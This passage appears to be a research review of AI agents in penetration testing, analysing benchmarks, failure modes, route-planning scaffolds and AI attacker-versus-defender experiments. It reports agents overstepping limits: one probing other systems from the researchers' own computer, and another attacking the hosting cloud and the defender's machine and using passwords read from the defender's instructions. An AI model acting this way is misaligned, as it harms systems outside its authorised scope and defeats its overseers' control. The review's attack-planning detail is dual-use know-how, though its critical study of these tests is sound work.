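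The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the drop, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had already solved on the original code. If an agent works better with some ways of organising a program than others, this selects programs whose original organisation suits it, and almost any substantial rearrangement will look harmful.

A small test with reversed edits fits this explanation. On four tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the original code, 41.7% after repeated code was moved into shared functions, and 8.3% after the reverse edit. It would be odd if opposite edits both made the code inherently harder to read. Selection probably doesn't explain everything, though, because Claude Opus 5's success rate also fell, from 26.7% to 17.6%, and the researchers hadn't used its results to choose the tasks.

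### Why the two experiments disagree

The agents in the Evolve-CTF experiment still succeeded after most single changes, while those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment often did not. The tasks explain much of the difference. Evolve-CTF's short Python challenges came with instructions and a few files, and the models could solve nearly all of the originals, so they could handle some added difficulty. The CyberGym agent had to search a whole program for a flaw that nobody had described, and even the best combination failed on more than a third of its attempts before anyone edited the code.

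Evolve-CTF's insertions leave the original lines in place, so an agent that can identify the useless code can skip it, whereas natural edits change the working code itself. Their median size ranged from 154 to 7,215 changed lines, depending on the type of edit, but larger edits didn't generally hurt agents' performance more.

The results conflict most clearly on renaming. It barely hurt the Evolve-CTF agents' performance, but it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success on CyberGym from 63.3% to 23.3%. Zhu and colleagues mention confusing variable names as a possible reason, and misleading names should do more harm than the random ones in Evolve-CTF. Names probably also matter more in a large program, where an agent uses them to decide which files to open.

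Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs on altered versions of six tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in their original form. The model ran out of budget in only 20% of these runs. In the other 80%, it produced an input that didn't trigger the flaw, then stopped. Failed runs were shorter than successful ones, averaging 7,091 output tokens compared with 8,685.

This suggests that altered code does more than make agents work harder. The agent had instructions to test its input and stop once the input caused a crash, so it had a way to discover that its answer was wrong. The paper doesn't establish whether the agent misread the test result, settled on the wrong flaw or gave up.

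### When the remembered solution no longer works

Both experiments change how the code looks but not its solution. In the office example, the equivalent would be rewriting the service on the front machine while keeping its flaw, the settings file and the password. The three steps in the write-up would still work, and none of the five kinds of deviation is present.

A high score on a test that alters familiar challenges is evidence that an agent can read unfamiliar code and doesn't depend on superficial cues. But an agent could still get that score by following a remembered method without questioning it. A low score may mean only that the agent couldn't find the flaw.

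To measure plan revision, an experiment would have to block the remembered solution and leave another route open. Chen and colleagues did something similar in medicine by altering patient descriptions. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no equivalent for agents that carry out attacks, although the search was too narrow to rule one out.

The study closest to this question is *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in five non-public software environments. Some contained unrepaired flaws that the researchers had reported privately. In part of the study, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read the defender's repairs. The researchers also examined 524 testing periods in which the original attack had stopped working. Another attack succeeded in 92 of them (about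 18%).

Those 92 cases show that a second route can remain after the first one closes, but the researchers were measuring the quality of the repairs. The other 432 may have had no second route to find. The flaws also had no public write-ups, so the agents could not recall a published solution. An attacker that can read the repair can see what has changed, while the agent at the office can see only that its first step has failed.

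## When a plan fails, do agents change course?

Researchers have to read transcripts to learn what an agent did after its plan stopped working, because a success rate on an altered challenge doesn't show this. Those who have read them describe two opposite mistakes. Some agents stick with a route long after it has stopped producing results, and others find a usable weakness but leave it to look for something else.

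### Why 200 runs failed

Deng and colleagues collected 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five scaffolds. The targets were the 104 web challenges in the XBOW benchmark, 13 practice machines, and GOAD, a simulated Windows network of five machines. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

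If an agent described the right approach but couldn't carry it out, the researchers blamed a gap in its tools or knowledge. If it had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but still didn't reach the goal, they blamed its planning or memory.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found | 18% |
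| Committed to one route too early | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and acting | 12% |
| Completed separate stages but couldn't join them up | 12% |

Gaps in tools or knowledge account for 42% of the failures, and problems with planning and memory account for 58%. The researchers use "poor balance" to describe an agent that keeps scanning and never attacks, which is the opposite of committing too early. So only 16% of the runs are clear cases of an agent sticking with a bad route.

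Forgetting is slightly more common, and in a transcript it can look like stubbornness, because an agent that loses track of a password repeats old steps to find it again. Peng and colleagues saw similar trouble in a challenge that requires combining several flaws. In 83.3% of runs, the agent either didn't find all the flaws or couldn't combine them.

The 58% depends heavily on the choice of targets. On XBOW, where most tasks take one to three steps, 68% of failures were gaps in tools or knowledge. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were failures of planning or memory. If the sample had been proportional to the number of tasks in each set, most of it would have come from XBOW, and failures of planning or memory would have been the minority. The paper doesn't break the failures down by model, so it can't show whether GPT-5 failed in different ways from GPT-4o.

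On Falafel, one of the practice machines, PentestGPT persisted with a failing plan. It obtained the site's passwords in scrambled form and tried 47 times to recover the originals, without success. It never considered using a flaw in how the site compared passwords, which would have let it in without the originals.

### Estimating how hard a route is

According to Deng and colleagues, most of these planning failures have one cause, which is that the agent can't tell whether a route needs 3 more steps or 30. Without that estimate, it doesn't know when to abandon a route or when it has explored enough. Their own scaffold, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty index for each route:

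Difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

| Symbol | Meaning | How the scaffold gets it |
|---|---|---|
| H | Steps remaining | The model's estimate, rescaled from 0 to 1 against the other open routes |
| E | Confidence in the evidence | An average over the findings on the route, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for working access |
| C | Context load | The share of the model's context already in use |
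| S | Past success | The success rate on this route so far, smoothed so that one failure doesn't reduce it to zero |

H is relative because the model's raw estimates are poor. In 50 test runs with GPT-4o, the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked routes in roughly the right order.

The scaffold does more reconnaissance if the index is above 0.6 and attacks if the index is below 0.3. In between, the model chooses. The scaffold drops a route whose index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but can reopen it if a newly discovered password might help. It also gives each route a promise score, which rises with success and falls with failure. It chooses the next route by combining this score with a bonus for neglected routes and a penalty for difficulty.

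Suppose the agent at the office has failed three times to exploit the known flaw. The version number matches, so its confidence is 0.5. The route looks like the shortest available, and the agent has used 20% of its context. The usual smoothing formula gives an index of about 0.35, so the model has to decide what to do. A hundred more failures would raise the index only to about 0.39, because past failures can contribute at most 0.2.

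The rule for dropping routes is also hard to trigger. A route that looks longer than any other, rests entirely on guesses and has never worked scores only 0.71 on those three parts of the index. The index can't pass 0.8 until the agent has used more than 45% of its context, and context use has little to do with whether the route is any good. The researchers nevertheless report that the scaffold dropped 4.2 routes per machine on average.

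The promise score is probably a large part of why the agent moves on. Each failure lowers the score by the same formula whether the step usually works or rarely does, so the score isn't a Bayesian belief.

### Does better planning confirm the diagnosis?

Deng and colleagues tested the new scaffold with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the 13 practice machines, the scaffold changed course much more readily than the original PentestGPT. It explored 7.8 routes per machine instead of 3.2, went 5.1 steps deep before switching instead of 12.4, and made 2.6 successful switches instead of 0.4.

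They also report that adding the difficulty estimate cut planning failures from 58% to 27% while gaps in tools stayed the same, and they treat this as confirmation of their diagnosis. The claim makes sense if 27% is a share of the original 200 runs, which would mean that 62 runs that had failed because of planning now succeed. If 27% were instead a share of the runs that still failed, gaps in tools would have risen from 42% to 73%. The paper doesn't describe the sample or the method behind the comparison, so the comparison is weak evidence.

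A better test in the same paper adds the parts of the scaffold one at a time, using GPT-5.2 in thinking mode.

| Scaffold | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimate and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With structured memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The estimate comes with the tree search, so some or all of that improvement may come from keeping a record of the alternatives. Structured memory, which mainly stops the agent from losing what it has found, helped almost as much. This is evidence against the idea that one missing estimate explains everything.

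In the closest thing to an isolated test, from the paper's appendix on tuning, changing course more often helped only up to a point. With GPT-4o on 30 retired practice machines, the scaffold completed 68.4% of subtasks when difficulty had no effect on the choice of route. With the normal penalty for difficulty, it completed 73.8%, and the share of steps on which the agent backed up to another route rose from 12% to 34%. Doubling the penalty raised that share to 51%, but completion fell to 69.8%.

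In the same appendix, giving up sooner wasted fewer attempts but wrongly dropped more routes. A setting that dropped routes quickly wasted 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones and wrongly dropped 8.4% of routes. The setting that waited longest wasted 6.9 attempts and wrongly dropped 1.2%. The chosen setting wasted 4.1 attempts and wrongly dropped 2.8%.

PentestGPT v2 mistakenly gave up on the correct route into PlayerTwo, the only practice machine it couldn't break into. It correctly identified an unusual service with no public documentation, but dropped that route after failing three times to find a flaw. The index can't distinguish a hard route from an impossible one, because both produce repeated failures and long estimates.

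I think the diagnosis is partly right. Agents perform better with some measure of how an attack route is going, but that measure alone improves results by about five percentage points, and the researchers tested this on the same machines they used to tune the system.

### Finding a weakness and then leaving it

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with the opposite problem. The researchers chose 30 XBOW challenges covering 14 types of flaw. XBOW has no official solutions, so they solved all 30 by hand, which let them check how far each agent got along the correct route.

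The researchers built three scaffolds. The first had only an executor. The second added an evaluator, which scored each proposed action and could send it back for improvement. The third also had a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan before the executor started. All three used GPT-5, with a limit of 50 steps per run. For comparison, the researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5.

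Each of the four systems solved 19 challenges. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the identical scores reflect fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. With the older GPT-4.1, the executor alone solved 9.

The evidence for the ceiling is weaker than it looks. The GPT-5 scaffolds had three attempts at each challenge and got credit for any success, while Claude Code had one. In a single attempt, the executor solved 15 challenges on average and the version with a planner solved nearly 18. PentestGPT v2 with Opus 4.5, which had three attempts, failed only 9 of all 104 XBOW challenges, so it solved at least 21 of these 30.

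The researchers call the wandering "scholar-like enumeration", in which the agent works through plausible but irrelevant possibilities. They give two examples, both from the executor working alone. In one, the agent discovered at step 9 that it could open other customers' receipts by changing the order number. It then guessed at hidden pages for six steps, found none, returned to the receipts and captured the flag at step 22. The detour was wasteful but fairly short, and a human tester might have made some of the same checks.

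In the other example, the agent found a way around a site's input filter by step 31. It then searched the site's images and style files for text resembling a flag until it ran out of steps. The challenge involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in a visitor's browser. The agents had no browser, and the researchers blame this for their failure on every such challenge. The agent may have turned to searching files because it had no way to use the filter bypass.

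Failing to recognise the flaw was a bigger problem overall. The planner recognised the type of flaw in 23 challenges, and the agents solved 19 of those. Three of the other four involved cross-site scripting. In the remaining seven, neither the planner nor Claude Code recognised the flaw.

The agents consistently missed flaws in an application's own logic. For example, a shop might let a customer use the same voucher twice, even though every line of its code works as the programmer intended. To find that flaw, an agent has to work out what the shop is supposed to do. The agents mostly searched for standard technical flaws instead. An agent that does this may change its approach many times without questioning its assumption that the flaw is a standard one.

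### Giving up on a target

An agent facing many targets also has to decide when to move on from one. In *CyberExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) placed 40 vulnerable web services on one virtual machine and tested five models on them without telling the models where the flaws were.

Their scaffold assigns each service to up to seven agents, which work one after another. Each agent has a budget of $0.30, which it can ask to extend, and passes on a record of what failed. A supervising model suggests what the next agent should try. If several attempts find nothing of at least medium severity, the scaffold labels the service a dead end. Stopping therefore depends largely on the scaffold, although an agent can also give up.

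| Model | Correct flags / flags submitted | Average rounds, solved services | Average rounds, dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 / 10 | 18 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 / 11 | 23 | 105 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 / 10 | 59 | 153 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 / 8 | 462 | 1,800 |
| Qwen 3 | 3 / 17 | 297 | 1,053 |

Agents spent 2.6 to 4.6 times as many rounds on dead ends as on solved services. Rani and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they persist too long with wrong hypotheses.

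The ratio doesn't establish that, because even a very sensible agent would spend longer on its failures. A search stops once it succeeds, but otherwise continues until the agent gives up or the money runs out. All 40 services also had a flaw, so an agent wasn't necessarily wrong to keep looking. "Solved" has a loose meaning here too, since the paper's averages imply that GPT-5.2 solved 22 services, though it submitted only 6 correct flags.

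With the same scaffold and budget, GPT-5.2 often chose to quit, while Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept going until the budget ran out.

Rani and colleagues also tested whether longer chains help. With Opus 4.5, the scaffold marked 10 services as solved when it allowed ten agents at $0.15 each or seven at $0.30. With four agents at $1.00 each, it marked about 15, judging by the paper's averages. The researchers argue that extra agents mostly add fruitless exploration. That may be true, but the larger total budget could explain the improvement just as well. Four agents at $1.00 could spend $4.00 on a service before any extensions, compared with $1.50 or $2.10 in the other settings.

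Counting rounds also doesn't show what the agents were doing. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten practice machines and scored them on intermediate milestones. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of them on average. In the transcripts, the researchers found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps and then tended to get lost. Some quit too early, and others repeated the same failing commands or started over several times. The paper doesn't report how common each pattern was.

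The scaffold prompted each agent to reflect on its progress and plan its next actions every five steps, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep the agents on track. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also observed that agents rarely saved intermediate results and so repeated many steps, which is consistent with the forgetting that Deng and colleagues found.

Sometimes an agent changes course when it should stop. In one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' live runs, the agent kept going from the researchers' own computer after the target machine was shut down. It scanned the local network and began probing other systems. The researchers stopped it and fixed the fault in their setup.

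The newest models in these transcript studies, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026 and appear only in some of Peng and colleagues' comparisons. The rest date from 2025 or earlier. Stopping too soon may now be the more common error, since most of Zhu and colleagues' failed runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, ended before the budget ran out. But in those runs the model was looking for flaws in source code, and it may behave differently when it attacks a live target.

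### Do planners and critics help?

The agent that failed 47 times to recover a password gave too little weight to its failures, while the agent that left the receipts page gave too little weight to its success. Since both agents weighed evidence poorly, simply telling an agent to persist less or to stay focused may only replace persistence with wandering, or the reverse.

A separate planner seems to reduce wandering. Bouchari and colleagues ran each of their GPT-5 scaffolds three times on all 30 challenges.

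| Scaffold | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 |

The planner made the agent more consistent but didn't let it solve anything new. The planner's own contribution is the difference between the last two rows, and three extra successes in 90 runs could easily be luck. The drop in steps is more convincing. Successful runs took about 11 steps with every scaffold, so most of the drop must have come from failed runs ending sooner. The executor alone often ran to the 50-step limit, while the version with a planner typically quit at around 40. The average cost per challenge fell from $0.90 to $0.59, but the average time rose from under 6 minutes to more than 15.

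An evaluator that judges one action at a time can't see the whole transcript, so it may approve a series of steps that are each sensible but lead nowhere. The researchers also suspect that the evaluator and executor get stuck in loops, because the evaluator rejected more actions in failed runs than in successful ones. But the failed runs were longer. On medium challenges, the evaluator rejected nearly the same share of steps in failed runs (16%) as in successful ones (14%), and on easy challenges it rejected a smaller share in failed runs.

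A critic that sees the agent's history can do more to help it change course. In Rani and colleagues' scaffold, a critic joins after three agents have failed on a service and can interrupt the next agent with advice. In one case study, the first agent suspected a particular flaw and the second confirmed it, but a filter blocked every attempt to exploit it. The supervising model's confidence in the flaw rose from 55% to 75% as evidence came in. The fifth agent tried the common ways around the filter, but none worked, and the critic suggested some it hadn't tried. The sixth agent used one of these and captured the flag.

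This was a hand-picked success, and the critic raised a false alarm after the agent had already won. But it shows why counting failures isn't enough to decide when to drop a route. The chain was right to keep its hypothesis and change its method, and a rule that dropped any route after three failed agents would have ended the attack too early.

Adding agent roles doesn't always improve results. Peng and colleagues found that three of the six best scaffolds on easy and medium challenges used a single agent. Kimi CLI and Claude Code, two general-purpose coding agents given only brief instructions, scored 72 and 69 points, more than most of the scaffolds built for penetration testing. The researchers consider memory management a key factor in performance, and some multi-agent designs did worse because they did this poorly.

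A plan can help an agent weigh evidence by giving it expectations to check. In Bouchari and colleagues' scaffold, however, the planner wrote its plan at the start and the executor either followed it or quit. This worked well when the planner had recognised the flaw, but didn't help in the seven challenges where it hadn't. At the office, a fixed plan based on the write-up would be enough as long as the three steps still worked. If the settings file contained no password, the agent would need a new plan.

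## What happens when few systems are vulnerable or defences respond?

Nearly all the tests described so far gave the agent a target with a flaw to find. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt". When most machines are not vulnerable, an agent also has to decide which ones to spend time on.

Suppose a quarter of the machines on a network have a flaw, and an agent that spends an hour attacking a machine has a 50% chance of breaking in if the machine has the flaw and no chance if it doesn't. An hour on an untried machine then has a 12.5% chance of success. If that hour fails, the chance that the machine has the flaw drops from 25% to about 14%. A second hour there has only a 7% chance of success, so the agent should move on to an untried machine. An agent with the CTF player's belief that every machine has a flaw would still expect the second hour to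 have a 50% chance.

### Adding sound services to a vulnerable machine

*Shell or Nothing* presents TermiBench, a benchmark of 510 machines built from 30 publicly documented flaws. Thirty of the machines run only the vulnerable service. The other 480 also run one, three, five or seven non-vulnerable services, with 120 machines at each level. The researchers drew these additional services at random from the 14 most common ones in a large internet scan. They stopped at seven because, by their analysis, typical home setups rarely run more.

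With 30 flaws and 120 machines per level, each flaw presumably appears four times at every level. If so, the levels differ only in the amount of distraction from services that aren't vulnerable, and an assessor can attribute any fall in success between levels to those services.

TermiBench gives the agent only a range of network addresses, and the agent succeeds only if it gains a remote command line on the target machine. Existing agents almost never succeeded. TermiAgent, the researchers' own scaffold, solved more than eight times as many of these tasks as the earlier agents, but only about 1.7 times as many CTF challenges.

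The realistic conditions apparently hurt the older agents much more than TermiAgent, although TermiAgent's result may still be small, since it is eight times a number close to zero. The comparison with CTFs also doesn't isolate the effect of services that aren't vulnerable, because the CTF challenges differ in their goals and often in their hints. The researchers say the older agents failed because they got lost in the information they had collected and lacked working attack code. Extra services would worsen the first problem but not the second.

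Every machine in TermiBench still has exactly one flaw, so an agent that assumes its target is vulnerable may waste time on the wrong service, but it is never wrong to keep attacking the machine.

### Mixing patched machines with vulnerable ones

PACEbench, from October 2025, adds whole machines with no vulnerabilities, which run fully patched copies of common applications such as WordPress. It has seven tasks with several machines each. In some, only one machine is vulnerable. Others have several vulnerable machines and several patched ones, and in the rest every machine is vulnerable. The agent isn't told how many vulnerabilities there are.

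For comparison, the benchmark has 17 tasks with a single vulnerable machine. It also has chained tasks, in which the agent can reach some machines only through others, and tasks with a firewall. A model got credit for a task if it succeeded in any of five attempts.

| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chained | Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
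| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 26% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(GPT-5-mini's 32% on chained tasks may be a misprint, because it doesn't fit the overall score that the paper gives the model.)

All six models that solved anything did worse against several machines than against one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the machines without vulnerabilities, which they say severely degrade the agents' reconnaissance and targeting. But the agents also had fewer steps per machine. They got 80 steps for a single machine and 150 for a whole group, so a group with three vulnerable machines left 50 steps for each. The open-source models also often ran out of context on the longer tasks.

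The paper's main example doesn't support its explanation very well. Several models exploited a particular flaw when the flawed machine was on its own, but none did in a task labelled BN_4, where the paper says that machine was mixed in with sound ones. But the paper defines BN tasks as containing only flawed machines. If the label is right, there were no sound machines to distract the models when they failed.

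In the three firewall tasks, a filter that blocks suspicious web requests protected an application with a known flaw. None of the seven models got past the filter in up to five attempts at each task. Liu and colleagues concluded that models could not yet defeat standard defences.

That was a reasonable description of those models, all of which are now more than a year old. It is little evidence of whether they could adapt, because the firewalls were current versions with no publicly known weaknesses, and an agent would have had to discover a new way through. An agent could have revised its plan sensibly after every failure and still scored zero. Some of the failures may also have had other causes, since even the best model failed on 10 of the 17 single machines, which had no firewalls.

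### Company networks in which most machines are sound

In *AgentCyberRange*, a separate group (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on eight simulated company networks. Each network has 15 to 23 machines, but only three to six are on the intended attack route. Across all eight networks, 113 of the 156 machines (72%) are off the route. The benchmark also includes 15 real web applications with 110 flaws in total.

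GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best of six combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers tested it with three levels of help and averaged the results of three runs.

| What the agent was told | Web flaws exploited | Internal targets compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Starting address only | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Also which web pages have flaws, or how the network is laid out | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Also the type of each web flaw, or the specific weaknesses on the network | 33.0% | 46.3% |

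On the web tasks, knowing where the flaws were doubled the success rate, and knowing their type added almost nothing. On the internal networks, agents benefited from a list of weaknesses and the machines that had them, but barely from a map. Finding the right target is evidently a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it, because GPT-5.5 missed more than half the targets even with the most help.

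The network score counts only compromised targets, so an agent loses no points for attacking a machine with no exploitable weakness, but it does use up some of its 500 steps and two hours. Liu and colleagues report that agents in failed runs wasted many steps on such machines and often couldn't tell which machines to try first. This finding comes from a reading of representative failures, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

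The agents did this even though their instructions warned that some entry points were hardened or decoys and told them not to spend equal effort on each. An agent on a real network may have to learn that from its own failures. The instructions also told the agents to use as many of their 500 steps as possible, which discouraged them from stopping.

In one failed task, the intended route ran through a company wiki. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically for the passwords they needed to continue. PentestGPT v2, the scaffold that estimates how difficult each route is, failed in the same way. Its rules help an agent choose among routes it has already found, but the agents never found the next one.

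Every task in these three benchmarks has at least one way to break in. The benchmarks can show that secure systems slow an agent down, but not whether the agent would ever conclude that a target is secure and report that.

### Getting past defences on a machine

Four of the eight networks in AgentCyberRange require the agent to get past defences. These include antivirus software and, in some networks, a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

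Some runs succeeded. When antivirus software removed an agent's means of controlling a machine, the agent could switch methods and quickly regain access. This is a real, if modest, plan revision, because the agent noticed that something had changed and found another way to reach the same goal.

Liu and colleagues give examples but no success rate, and they didn't run the same networks with the defences switched off. Their results also don't show progress from the zeros in PACEbench, because antivirus software that recognises known files is a very different obstacle from a firewall with no known weakness. The agents also repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs.

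### The same network with and without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 and had 60 minutes to capture one flag from each machine. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, and could change settings and close connections during the attack.

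| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One, on a single machine | 4 | 18–21 |
| One on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One with full control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 100% to 0% happened only on the smaller network, although the paper's introduction describes it for both. On the larger one, even without defences, the attacker captured only 20 of 30 flags because it never found the way into the part that held the databases.

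The paper's measure of defensive success has the same problem. It counts every flag the attacker didn't capture, so in one run it credits a lone defender on a database machine with protecting 33% of the flags. The attacker captured 20 flags in that run, the same number as with no defender.

Both zeros on the larger network occurred because the defenders set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The attacker had no route left, so its score doesn't measure its ability to find one. The time limit probably didn't matter much, since another hour would not have reopened the connections.

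On the smaller network, the defenders finished their main work in 3 to 15 minutes. With no defenders, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag, so the contest was largely over before the attacker had anything to respond to.

The score counts only flags, so a defender that cuts off the whole network gets full marks, even though the researchers told at least some of the defenders to keep services running. A real office couldn't defend itself this way for long, because its staff and customers need the servers.

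The runs with a single defender are more informative. On the smaller network, the defender secured one of two web servers, and the attacker switched to the other and captured four flags. This resembles an experiment missing from the altered challenges, in which one route closes and another stays open. It was an easy version, though, because both servers had the same flaw and the attacker could reuse its method on the new target.

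The detour delayed the first flag, which came after 53 minutes against one defender model and 38 against the other, compared with 29 minutes when there was no defender. The 60-minute limit probably doesn't explain why the attacker captured only four flags, because it captured the same number with 22 minutes left after the first flag as it did with 7.

### Longer attacks on commercial ranges

The same paper reports attacks on two larger ranges built by CYBER RANGES, a company that sells training exercises to military, government and business customers. One imitates a technology company and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The defenders received administrative passwords, a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. The attacker started with only a few outside addresses.

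Real defenders know their own networks, so some of this advantage is realistic. But it means the results compare an informed defender with an uninformed attacker, rather than a model's skill at attacking with its skill at defending.

| Range | Defender | Machines fully controlled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 6 of 13 | 5 h 4 min |
| Technology company | None, second session | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
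| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare and government | None, first session | 3 of 15 | 4 h 10 min |
| Healthcare and government | None, all sessions | 16 | About 48 h |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

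(The figure of 16 includes machines that the attacker discovered beyond the original 15.)

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Claude defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% on the first range and from 16 to none on the second. Both comparisons use the attacker's best result without a defender. The other undefended session on the first range ended with 6 compromised machines, the same number as the defended session, though some workstations had crashed. The attack took longer with the defender present, which is better evidence that the defender helped. The attacker still eventually gained control of the accounts for the whole company network.

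The comparison on the second range is between about 48 hours of attacks and less than 7. In the first undefended session, which lasted just over 4 hours, the attacks took control of only three machines, all firewalls, so a fall to none is much less impressive than it would be from 16.

The run with alias2-mini makes the second result even harder to interpret. That defender put its firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack, but the attacker still took over nothing. The researchers credit strong passwords and other existing protections. The same protections were in place when an attacker facing no defender took over three firewalls in about the same time. Apparently the attacker can take over zero or three firewalls even when the defence barely changes.

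The researchers did only one defended run for each range and defender model, and the paper gives a single result for each arrangement on the smaller networks. They acknowledge that results vary between runs and that one run isn't enough to judge a defence.

### Did the attacker fail to adapt?

In some of these runs the attacker clearly adapted. On the technology company's range, the Claude defender changed all the main account passwords but not the factory password on the monitoring system, which had logged the new passwords as the defender set them. The attacker got into the monitoring system, found an administrator's new password and used it.

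Part of what looks like a response to the defender was routine. The attacker had used the same monitoring system when there was no defender. Against alias2-mini, which never changed the passwords, it also found an administrator's password in the monitoring data. It may search such records whether or not anybody has changed a password. The run shows that the attacker could recover from losing its old passwords, but not that it had worked out what the defender was doing.

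On the healthcare and government range, the Claude defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent about six hours trying several different ways around the block rather than repeating one plan. One attempt reached a login prompt, but the attacker had no valid password.

It is less clear whether another route existed. The researchers list several mistakes by the defender, including unchanged default passwords on internal systems, but most of these would have helped only an attacker who was already inside.

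The attacker was also instructed to adjust its method after one failure, try a different technique after two and return to reconnaissance after three. A model without that rule might take longer to change course. The attacker was also advised to wait 10 to 30 minutes between some failed attempts, which would have used up much of a 60-minute session. It seems to have mostly ignored this advice, because the researchers describe it as noisy and think their results probably overstate how easily a defender can detect an attack.

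### What the companies gain from the result

The paper's authors work mainly for Alias Robotics, which makes the scaffold and alias2-mini, and CYBER RANGES, which makes the two commercial ranges. The paper declares no competing interests, although both companies benefit if customers conclude that ordinary ranges are too easy and that AI defenders are the remedy.

According to the abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the single defenders on the smaller networks, several of which made little or no difference, and the alias2-mini defender, which lost 11 of 13 machines. That defender had locked itself out of its own computer four hours into the exercise. The body of the paper reports all these failures in detail.

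Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, because attackers and defenders will improve together. This may work if the defender has to keep the network usable. If it can disconnect everything, every attacker scores zero, and the test distinguishes between them no better than if they all scored 100%.

### Looking for a route outside the test

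When the defences blocked the systems it was meant to attack, the attacker sometimes turned to systems outside the exercise. During development, it targeted the cloud platform that hosted the range, the management network and the defender's own computer. In one experiment, where the attacker and defender shared a host machine, the attacker read the defender's instructions, found administrative passwords in them and used these to bypass the defences.

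The researchers responded by listing the forbidden systems in the attacker's instructions and putting the two agents on separate machines. The attacker had done well by the usual measure of flexibility, because it recognised that its route had closed and found another that worked. But a human tester who did this to a client's hosting company would have broken the terms of the job. An assessor who rewards an agent for finding another way in therefore also has to check who owns the systems it goes through.

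## How do agents respond to planted false evidence?

To avoid a decoy, an agent has to doubt an apparent success. If the agent at the office finds a password in the settings file, that is what the write-up led it to expect, even if a defender planted the password that morning.

Suppose that before opening a file, an agent thinks there is a 60% chance it contains a real password, a 10% chance it contains a planted one and a 30% chance it contains none. If the agent finds a password, the chance that the password is real rises to about 86% (0.6 / 0.7), and the chance that it is planted rises to about 14%. The odds of real to planted stay at six to one because the agent would find a password in either case. To tell the two apart, the agent needs some other observation, such as whether the file agrees with everything else it has seen.

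Using the password might also show whether it is real, but it could set off an alarm. At odds of six to one that the password is real, using it makes sense unless an alarm would hurt the attacker more than six times as much as access would help. So an agent that uses a password it slightly suspects may be reasoning well, particularly in a test where alarms have no consequences.

In principle, agents should cope with decoys better than scripts do. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep working on a decoy machine (a honeypot) it has selected, while an agent can use signs of deception to decide whether to continue. But an agent learns about its target mainly from the target's replies, as *AgentTrap* (2026) notes, and the defender controls those replies.

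### Decoys that took most of an agent's commands

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents software for testing decoys on emulated networks. One network is modeled on the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers exploited a known flaw in web servers, found database passwords in an unencrypted file and copied the data. The attack on the office follows the same pattern.

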